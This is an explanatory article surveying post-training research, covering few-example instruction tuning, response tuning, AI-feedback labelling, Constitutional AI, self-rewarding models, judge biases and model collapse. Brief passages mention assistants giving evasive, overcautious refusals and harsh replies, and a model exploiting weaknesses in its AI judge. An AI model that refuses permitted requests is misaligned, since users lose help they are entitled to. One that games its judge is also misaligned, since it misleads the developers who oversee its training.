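Much of the gap appeared in the second turn. GPT-4's base version scored 7.96 on first turns and 5.04 on second turns, probably because each of URIAL's examples contains only one exchange. Extending the examples to two exchanges raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still short of the tuned model's 7.73. Adding single-turn examples stopped improving first-turn scores at about 10 to 30 examples.

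Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and training on the same examples. For Mistral-7B v0.2, the two gave nearly equal first-turn scores up to 50 examples, and training scored higher beyond that. For Llama 3.1 8B, training needed at least 2,000 examples to match the best result from prompting with 20 or 30. Training did better on second turns for both models, even though both methods used only single-turn examples. Prompting can therefore be the better use of a very small dataset, but adding more examples to the prompt helps little.

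### Answers without questions

In one of these experiments, the researchers removed the questions from URIAL's prompt and left only the answers. Mistral's first-turn score fell only slightly, from 6.99 to 6.94. Two other groups found a similar effect in training, using a method called response tuning.

Instruction tuning trains a model on $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a response $y$ given an instruction $x$. Response tuning removes the instruction and trains on $p(y)$, the probability of the response alone. The model then sees what responses look like in general, but not which instruction each one answers. For example, it may train on recipes, but never on a request for a recipe followed by one.

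Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on LIMA's answers alone and another on the full question-answer pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the answers-only copy won 43.3% of comparisons with the copy trained on pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% against the same copy. Restatements of the question in LIMA's answers do not explain the result, because few answers contain them and removing them made almost no difference in a second model.

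A better explanation is that the base model can already match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues gave models an instruction and compared the probability they assigned to its answer with the probability they assigned to the answer to a different instruction. Base Llama 2 assigned the matching answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. The base model fails to answer because it assigns an even higher probability to other text, such as another question.

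Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a recipe, 0.00001 to a poem, and nearly all the rest to further requests. If response tuning makes every kind of answer 900 times as likely, the recipe's probability rises to 0.9 and the poem's to only 0.009. The model now usually responds with a recipe, although no training example paired a recipe with a request for one.

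Base models could have learned these links from question-and-answer threads in their pretraining data. Developers also increasingly add instruction data to pretraining, which would make the result less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data, and the win rate was 43.7%.

Training on the wrong kind of answer also works to some extent. Llama 2 7B won 22.9% of comparisons after training only on poems and 23.7% after training only on school mathematics, though training on chess games gave no improvement. The researchers then used no training examples and instead adjusted the base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its response got longer, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 particular tokens. This version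 won 24.4%. A model at that level answers requests, but much less well than one tuned on 1,000 good examples.

Response tuning can also teach models to refuse unsafe requests. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) added refusals to the training answers but left out the requests. The trained models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on full pairs, so they must have learned which requests to refuse without training on refusals paired with requests.

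Training on full instruction-response pairs still helped with detailed instructions. An and colleagues tested requests that can be broken into separate requirements, and instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of the requirements while the response-tuned version met 69%. One request was for physics questions followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model wrote sensible questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

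### Style and correctness come apart

Most of the evidence so far consists of judgements about which response is better, and these can reward style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tests with known answers. They trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of a single task. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the LIMA-trained model scored 14.7% and the model trained on mathematics 46.5%. On questions that require finding one fact to look up another, the scores were 21% and 36%.

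GPT-4o then compared the responses, using the judging instructions from the LIMA experiments. On mathematics, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the far more accurate model 0.24% of the time. It did favour the more accurate model on the two-step questions, so style does not always determine its preference. But a high win rate is not evidence that a model can do mathematics.

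The researchers also sorted the models' errors by type. Formatting errors had largely stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall as the data grew. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.6.

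Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification, but their results do not prove that tuning taught the model to reason. Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly newer base model, scored 55.7% on GSM8K without tuning when An and colleagues put eight worked solutions in the prompt. That is higher than the 46.5% after training on 1,000 problems. The mathematics examples may therefore have helped partly by drawing out an ability the model already had, which LIMA's general examples failed to do.

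Part of the dispute comes from the hypothesis itself, which does not specify how well the tuned model has to perform. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this explicit by asking how much information it takes to adapt a model to a given standard:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

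Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ the required score, and $\theta$ the weights of a pretrained model. $P$ is a program that can use the model, and $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is its length in bits. The program might contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all compressed, but the model itself does not count towards the length. Under the hypothesis, a short program is enough to reach a high score on many hard tasks.

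For Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and the longer programs that the researchers tried did little better. For the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, however, accuracy kept rising until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. The results therefore support the hypothesis well for reaching a good score but poorly for reaching the best one. After the developers' own post-training, a program of about a kilobyte was enough for either of the two smaller models tested to perform near its best, though that training had included GSM8K problems. All these lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program might reach the same score.

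There is also direct evidence that post-training changes more than format. *Represented but misread* (2026) traced the effects of post-training by intervening inside models at different stages of training. The changes reached the early layers and affected the quality of the models' judgements. In some models, less of the relevant information was available at the point of answering after post-training than before it.

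### Small datasets for reasoning

Two projects in early 2025 extended the idea to competition mathematics. Both trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long worked solutions and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 problems and raised the score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Making the model reason for longer, by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, raised the score to 56.7%. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 problems and reached 57.1%, up from 16.5% in its own test of the same starting model.

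Ye and colleagues argue that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and that the examples showed it how to use that knowledge in long, self-checking solutions. When they trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 examples, it scored only 10.0%. The newer model had seen better mathematical data in pretraining, which the examples could not replace.

The solutions did not all have to be correct. Only 53.6% of those in the *s1* dataset were, about the same share as in Self-Instruct. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), which used 17,000 examples, likewise concludes that the structure of a demonstration matters more than its content. More data still helped, as a model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on the same AIME problems.

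Reasoning models also continue to differ from base models further into a response than chat models do. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated URIAL's token comparison in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and smaller models without reasoning training. Disagreement fell to about 20% of tokens early in the response, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. A small reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout, so size does not explain the difference. Most disagreements came at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait" and "perhaps".

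Those seemingly stylistic words can change the rest of a response. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model, which solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems, with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which solved 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens, raised the score to 18.4% and nearly doubled the length of the solutions. Just making the base model open with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%.

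The same caution applies to the 77.7% agreement in the URIAL comparison. At every position, the base model was continuing an answer the tuned model had begun. A few changed tokens can also make a large difference to the whole answer.

### Few examples, much work

How many examples a model needs depends on what they are for. Getting a base model to answer at all requires none, and about 100 can be enough to teach it the format. To handle follow-up questions and detailed requirements, a model needs examples of them, though just 30 dialogues greatly improved LIMA's handling of follow-up questions. For multi-step reasoning, a small dataset can work well if pretraining has covered the subject thoroughly, but accuracy keeps rising with more data.

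A small number of examples can still represent a lot of human work. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that writing such examples takes considerable mental effort and is hard to scale. Volunteers wrote most of LIMA's answers, and other volunteers voted on many of them, which amounts to free preference data. URIAL's three answers imitate the style of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences.

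The reasoning datasets took even more work to build. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, had Google's Gemini write the solutions, and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on the full collection was not much better than training on the selected 1,000. Sets of 1,000 chosen by only one of these criteria scored between 26.7% and 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for the set chosen by all three. Selection therefore saved computation, but the questions still had to be collected.

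Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and used several models to filter out the easier ones. Human experts and reasoning models supplied the solutions, and the whole research team studied them to decide what made a good one. In a separate test on 500 problems, the best grade of solution gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than the worst. Both projects also began with a model that its developer had already instruction-tuned. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) observes that the filtering effort for such datasets has moved earlier in the pipeline. The program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report also leave out this kind of work, because they measure the finished program and not the search that produced it.

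## Can AI judgements replace human preference labels?

Even if models write all the instruction data, preference training still requires comparisons between responses. In late 2022, researchers began using models to make these comparisons, an approach known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). On some common tasks, models trained on AI labels now perform as well as those trained on crowdworkers' labels. But AI judges tend to repeat the same kinds of mistakes, so collecting more of their labels doesn't help. Several recent methods use a small number of human labels to find or correct these errors.

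### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) set out in *Constitutional AI* to train a harmless assistant without human labels identifying harmful responses. They replaced the labels with a list of 16 principles, which they called a constitution. Many of the principles were variations on choosing the less harmful response.

In the first phase, a model trained only to be helpful revised its own answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. It criticised each answer using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrote the answer to address the criticism, and went through four such rounds for each prompt. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it first recommended an app, then noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and finally advised against it. The researchers then tuned a base model on the revised answers, mixed with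 ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. Large models did about as well when they revised their answers without a critique.

AI comparisons came in the second phase. The newly tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and another model, the feedback model, compared them as options A and B in a multiple-choice question, with one of the principles as the criterion. Its probabilities for A and B became the label, so a pair could be labelled 70% for A instead of an outright win. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF.

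People still judged helpfulness, providing 135,296 comparisons to train the reward model, while AI provided 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, all the helpfulness prompts, and the worked examples that showed the model how to critique and revise. The process started from a helpful model that was itself trained on human comparisons.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". But the comparison favoured the new model, because the older harmlessness labels were based on a different standard from the new tests. When Anthropic collected those labels, workers had tended to reward evasion. For the new tests, it told workers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an equally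 harmless one that dodged the question.

Written principles also make the standard easier to change, because researchers can edit a sentence instead of collecting new labels. Bai and colleagues edited their principles when models trained for too long became harsh, or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Principles that discouraged overreaction seemed to help.

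### AI and human labels side by side

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google directly compared human and AI labels, which Anthropic had not done. They had a large model, PaLM 2 L, relabel response pairs that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS.

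To label a pair, the large model first wrote its reasoning about which response was better. The researchers then read the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. They repeated this with the responses in the opposite order and averaged the results.

In a study by Lee and colleagues, human evaluators found almost no difference between a model trained with AI feedback and one trained with human feedback on two of three tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, they preferred the AI-feedback model to the starting model 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In head-to-head comparisons on these tasks, the AI-feedback model won 50% and 52% of the time respectively, neither significantly different from an even split. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's responses harmless, compared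 with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the starting model. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

With the best prompts, the AI labels matched the human labels on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. In an earlier study, human annotators agreed with each other on 73–77% of summary pairs. The 78% figure is slightly inflated because it covers only summary pairs where the human annotator was confident.

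Smaller labellers were less accurate, and PaLM 2 XS matched the human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs. Yet when it supplied the labels, evaluators still preferred the trained model to the starting one 68% of the time. This is probably because a reward model learns patterns shared across many labels, so random errors mostly cancel out. It still learns errors that consistently favour the same kind of response.

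The researchers also tried dropping the reward model and having the labeller score each response during reinforcement learning. The labeller rated a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ from 1 to 10, and the score was the average of those ratings weighted by their probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, is more precise than taking a single rating. A response with a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9 scores 8.4. With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, evaluators preferred the model trained directly on these scores to the one trained through a reward model in 60% of comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses some of the labeller's information and becomes outdated as training moves the model's responses away from the kind the reward model learned from. On helpful dialogue,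 the judge was a copy of the starting model, yet evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time.

### Models that judge themselves

A model that improves by judging its own responses might be able to repeat the process. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first tuned it on 3,200 human-written instruction examples and 1,630 examples of how to score a response out of 5. A tuned model had written the scoring examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings.

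In each round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored every response three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair, and the model trained on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second. The model also became better at judging, but not at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

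This limit is easier to see in the simplified form of training that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives to a response. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%. If the penalty strength $\beta$ is 1, the ideal update squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The first answer rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two, whether or not it is correct. A judge that applies written criteria can do better, since it may detect a fault that the model failed to avoid when writing, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

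Later work tried to improve the judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own evaluations and trains on the better ones. The method is meant to keep the judge improving, because a judge that stops improving limits the model and can lead it to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of whole responses.

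*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) came close to matching a commercially developed model with very few labels. The researchers started from the base version of Llama 3 8B and used 5,000 instruction examples and 4,000 human scores of responses on a scale from 0 to 10. No other model wrote any of the additional training data. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 200 responses to each of 50,000 new prompts, and the researchers tuned the base model on the responses that an AI judge scored highest. The project generated 100 million responses in total and used 512 high-end processors for about five days.

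The resulting model won 22.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length, compared with 22.9% for Meta's official tuned version, which used millions of human annotations. Yasunaga and colleagues did not test safety in depth or claim to match Meta's model on every kind of task.

Much of the work went into improving the judge. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two responses, the base model scored 49% with three examples in its prompt. Tuning it on the 4,000 human scores raised this to 67%. Averaging the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, raised it to 85%, probably because whole-number scores had produced many ties. Further training on 20,000 of the judge's own scores raised it to 86%. But on the hardest chat comparisons, the final judge was right only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

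### Preferences or answers from a stronger model?

Open-source projects often use a stronger model as the judge, though they could train on that model's answers instead. In the common recipe in 2024, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for instruction tuning and the stronger GPT-4 then supplied the preferences. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) compared this recipe with plain instruction tuning on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts.

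Instruction tuning on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat instruction tuning followed by training on AI preferences for every base model tested. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and supplied the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. The earlier gains from AI feedback had come largely from making up for the weak model that wrote the answers used in instruction tuning.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a simulation of 100 responses, ranked from worst to best. The student's responses centre on the 40th percentile and the teacher's on the 80th. Preference training can only favour the better of the student's own responses, which seldom include one as good as the teacher's typical response. Imitation moves the student straight to the teacher's level. Preference training could still help a student that sometimes produces better responses than the teacher's.

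This finding doesn't apply to human feedback, because recognising a good answer is easier for people than writing one, whereas a model can need more computation to compare two long responses than to write one answer. It also doesn't apply to self-rewarding models, which have no stronger teacher to imitate.

### What AI judges get wrong

AI judges have systematic biases. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, list three found in earlier tests: judges favour the response they see first, longer responses, and responses from models similar to themselves.

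Position bias is the easiest to handle. A developer can present each pair in both orders and average the probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, or count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes, as Yuan and colleagues did. The bias was worse in smaller judge models.

Length is harder to deal with because longer answers are sometimes better and people favour them too, so switching back to human labels would not remove the problem. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, both human and AI feedback led to longer responses, although both trained models still beat the starting model after a correction for length.

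A judge's preference for its own style can also distort the evaluation of a finished model. If GPT-4 writes the training answers, the trained model picks up some of its phrasing, and a GPT-4 judge biased towards such phrasing will rate the model too highly. The same can happen if the judge and the model that wrote the answers belong to one family, or if one of them was trained on the other's output.

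Sharma and colleagues' results may reflect the judge's bias towards its own style. GPT-4 wrote the answers used to train the best models and also judged the final comparison. Claude filled both roles when the researchers repeated the experiment. They point out that using the same model to provide the training preferences and judge the results should have helped the models trained on preferences. That is true, but a judge that favours its own style would also have helped the models trained to imitate it. A judge from an unrelated model family would provide a better test.

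Models' predictions of what readers will like also differ from what readers vote for. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. They then asked models from four families to write answers aimed at each level. For the higher levels, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Among the real answers, votes were more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning.

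The researchers also trained a predictor to identify the level each of the models' answers had aimed for, then applied it to the real answers. It identified the right level 24% to 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four levels. The way the models' answers varied from less to more engaging therefore did not help predict users' votes.

Votes are an imperfect measure of preference because people also vote for jokes and popular opinions, and a developer might reasonably want an assistant's reasoning to be more explicit than that in a popular forum post. But direct choices gave a similar result. When the researchers rewrote the models' answers to remove excess explanation, human evaluators preferred them to matching real answers in 67.4% of comparisons.

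These biases matter more as AI judgements spread to other parts of the pipeline. Lambert notes that the methods developed for preference labels are now also used to evaluate finished models and score responses against rubrics during training.

### Sending the right pairs to people

Combining human and AI labels can limit these errors, but simply pooling them achieves little. Lee and colleagues found that adding AI labels to human ones gave no improvement over human labels alone. If 1,000 human labels are pooled with 20,000 AI labels that share a bias, the reward model will mostly learn that bias. Human labels help more on pairs the AI has labelled wrongly, but it is difficult to find those pairs without having people label everything.

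Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find them. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then returns to the same pairs and calculates how much higher the reward model scores the response that GPT-4o chose than the one it rejected:

$$\Delta = r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern in the data. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3 corresponds to a 95% probability that the chosen response is better. A gap of −1 corresponds to only 27%, so the reward model scores the rejected response higher even though it was trained on the opposite label. This can happen because the model learns features that hold across many pairs. A label that conflicts with those features has little influence on the model and is more likely to be wrong.

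The method ranks all pairs by this gap. It reverses the labels at the very bottom, where the reward model contradicts GPT-4o most strongly, without human review. People label the pairs just above those. A new reward model then trains on the human labels and on AI labels from higher up the ranking, which leaves out many doubtful ones. Each human label appears several times in the training data because there are too few to have much effect otherwise. The process repeats, with each new reward model exposing different mistakes. To save more labels, the researchers ran the process on a quarter of the data and used the last reward model to label the whole set.

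On Anthropic's dialogue data, agreement with the human labels in a separate test set rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%, with human labels for 6% of the full dataset. On the Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with human labels for 7%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped only slightly. Without the repeated human labels and the removal of doubtful AI labels, agreement after five rounds was about 76% on both datasets, roughly where it had started.

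Xu and colleagues then trained models on the labels by DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each with the instruction-tuned starting model.

| Source of the preference labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

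RLTHF outperformed fully human labelling, which the researchers attribute to its removal of noisy and inconsistent labels. But some of those inconsistencies may be real differences of opinion, and a method that removes them will favour the majority.

The method might also need a larger share of human labels where people disagree more. If two annotators agree on 77% of pairs, even someone who always knew the majority view could predict one annotator's labels at most 87% of the time. The final reward models, trained on the fully relabelled datasets, reached 91.8% accuracy on dialogue and 89.6% on summaries, so the test labels were probably more consistent than those of typical crowdworkers.

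Another way to save labels is to choose more carefully which responses to compare. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 models respond to each prompt and used a group of small reward models to estimate each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. Their two new methods pick pairs likely to differ greatly in quality. Models trained on these pairs needed as little as one-sixth of the labels to match or beat models trained on conventionally chosen pairs. An AI judge provided the labels, so the savings with human annotators have yet to be measured.

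These pairs have a clear winner, which makes them good examples to learn from. RLTHF sends people nearly the opposite kind, pairs whose winner is in doubt, because those are a good place to look for labelling errors.

### Correcting for the bias

Developers can also use human labels to measure how far the AI labels are off on average, then correct for that bias without finding individual mistakes. Survey statisticians have long used this approach, and Xia and colleagues apply it to preference training.

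Suppose an AI judge compares two models, A and B, on 20,000 pairs of responses and prefers A's response in 62% of them. People also label a separate 1,000 pairs. On those pairs the AI prefers A in 61% and people prefer A in 55%, so the AI overstates the preference for A by six percentage points. Subtracting this from the result on the large set gives the corrected estimate:

$$\hat{p} = 62\% - (61\% - 55\%) = 56\%$$

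The estimate is one percentage point higher than the 55% from human labels alone because the AI's results suggest that the 1,000 pairs happened to favour A slightly less than the 20,000 did.

The AI labels add more precision when the AI and people disagree on fewer individual pairs. With 1,000 human labels alone, the margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points. Adding 20,000 AI labels and applying the correction reduces it to about 1.8 points if the AI and people disagree on 8% of pairs, but only to 3.0 points if they disagree on 22%, as in Lee and colleagues' summaries.

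The correction assumes that the AI's average error is the same in both sets. Suppose the AI favours long responses, and A's responses are much longer than B's in the large set but only slightly longer in the small one. The small set would then understate the bias, and the true figure would be below 56%. The pairs that RLTHF sends to people would also be a poor choice for the small set, because RLTHF selects pairs that the AI is likely to have labelled wrongly. Choosing the small set at random avoids both problems.

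Even a sound correction adjusts only the average. It can't show which of the 20,000 labels are wrong, and an overall error of six points could be twelve points on half the topics and none on the rest. It also treats the human labels as the standard, which works only if people can judge the answers and the right people are judging.

When the two sets do differ, Xia and colleagues adjust for it by weighting. If a kind of response pair is twice as common in the AI-labelled set as in the human-labelled set, each human-labelled example of it counts double. This works only if every kind of pair in the large set also appears in the small one. They then apply the same subtraction to the training loss:

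$$L = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \left[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{AI}}$ is the average DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs, $n$ is the number of pairs with both AI and human labels, and $w_i$ is the weight of pair $i$. The loss on that pair, $\ell_i$, is calculated once with each label. Where the two labels agree, the bracket is zero and the pair adds nothing to the correction. Where they disagree, the correction pushes training away from the AI's choice and towards the human one. The human-labelled set's contribution to the theoretical limit on the remaining error depends on the disagreement rate divided by $n$. A judge that disagrees with people half as often therefore needs half as many human labels for the same guarantee on that part of the error.

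To test the method on Reddit summaries, the researchers adjusted a small AI judge to favour longer summaries until it agreed with the reference labels on only 63% of pairs. One-fifth of the training pairs had reference labels. A model trained on the pooled labels won 71.8% of comparisons with the dataset's own summaries, and the correction raised this to 74.6%. Training entirely on reference labels gave 81.6%, so the correction closed a little over a quarter of the gap. On dialogue, where the judge was adjusted to favour its own style, the correction closed about a third of the gap. In both tests, however, the reference labels came from another AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which also judged the comparisons. The results show that the method can move a model towards a chosen standard, but these tests don't measure how well it works with the less consistent labels that people give.

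## What goes wrong when models train on machine-written data?

Nearly half of the examples GPT-3 wrote in Self-Instruct had some flaw, but training on them still helped. The more serious faults of machine-written data are hard to see in any one example. When models train repeatedly on model output, what they write can become less varied. A model can also copy the style of a stronger model's answers without gaining the ability behind them, or pick up a trait that the answers never mention. And if many developers use similar data, their models may come to give similar answers.

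### Variety shrinks over repeated rounds

When each version of a model trains on the previous version's output, rare content tends to disappear first. Something that appears once in 1,000 texts will be missing from a random sample of 500 about 61% of the time, and a model trained on a sample without it is unlikely to produce it. Researchers call this progressive loss model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of it.

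The simplest case is a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is fixed by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose a program draws 100 samples from the curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 samples from the new curve, and so on. The fitted variance tends to be slightly too small, because the program measures distances from the samples' own mean, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. With $n$ samples per round and a starting variance of $\sigma_0^2$, the expected variance after $t$ rounds is

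$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so an average of about 37% remains after 100 rounds. A minority of runs with high variance raise that average, and half of all runs keep less than about 13%. The mean also drifts because later rounds don't correct earlier errors.

This calculation assumes that each round's data replaces the last. The result is very different if the program keeps all its earlier samples and adds to them. With equal batches, the second batch makes up half the data when it arrives, the third makes up a third, and so on. Their contributions to the lost variance shrink with the square of those shares:

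$$\text{expected share lost} \leq \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots\right) \approx \frac{1.64}{n}$$

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves a limit of $2/n$ on the expected loss for batches of any size, where $n$ is the number of real samples at the start. With 100 samples per batch, the expected loss never exceeds 1.64%, however many rounds follow.

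Accumulation limits the damage but can't correct errors in the original sample. For that, the program needs new real data. Turgeman and Tirer add batches that mix real and generated samples, without marking which are which. They prove that the fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the generated share of the new batch, $n_t$ is the size of that batch, and $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the whole collection after the batch is added. Each term is the share of the collection that is both new and real. Any fixed share of real data in the batches, however small, satisfies the condition, but convergence may be very slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the mean falls at the best possible rate, and using ten times as many equal-sized batches cuts the squared error by about 90%.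 If 90% of each batch is generated, the same increase cuts the squared error by only about 37%.

Moderate use of synthetic data seems safe for language models. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that performance held up over one to three rounds when 10–20% of the training data was synthetic.

Instruction tuning can go wrong in a less obvious way. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with human-written problems in mathematics and science and added 500 machine-written ones in each of five rounds. GPT-5 mini checked the answers. After each round, they trained a fresh copy of the starting model on all the data so far. The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks for three of the five models tested.

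| Training data | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.1% | 43.5% | 57.2% |
| Human-written problems only | 71.9% | 44.6% | 58.5% |
| Human-written plus Self-Instruct | 71.5% | 43.9% | 57.6% |
| Human-written plus KITE | 72.9% | 45.2% | 59.2% |

Accuracy did not collapse, which is what the theory of accumulation would predict. But all five models performed worse with 2,500 checked Self-Instruct examples added than with none, though the differences were under one percentage point.

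Luo and colleagues trace the problem to uneven changes in skill. After training on accumulated synthetic data, Llama 3 8B improved at problems about money and data, which it already handled well, and got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. A model left to generate its own problems tends to produce the kind it can already solve. These skill estimates are rough, because a language model labeled the skills each problem required and no expert checked the labels.

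The researchers' own method, KITE, works against this tendency. It prompts for problems that target the model's weak skills, then has the model answer each one ten times. If the answers all agree, the model probably has little to learn from the problem, and if they vary widely, the problem is probably too hard. KITE keeps the problems in between. In a longer test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose in all nine rounds, though by less each time.

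### Style without ability

Data from a stronger model avoids some of these problems, since the student is no longer limited to what it can already write. But the student may learn only the stronger model's style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' responses as good as ChatGPT's or better. Yet on tasks that the training data barely covered, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT.

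The likely reason is that every training answer has ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, while any particular fact may appear once or never. A student model that lacks the fact can still reproduce the style, so it learns to give wrong answers confidently. Gudibande and colleagues found that a better base model helped much more than additional imitation data, though imitation did work for narrow tasks that the data covered well.

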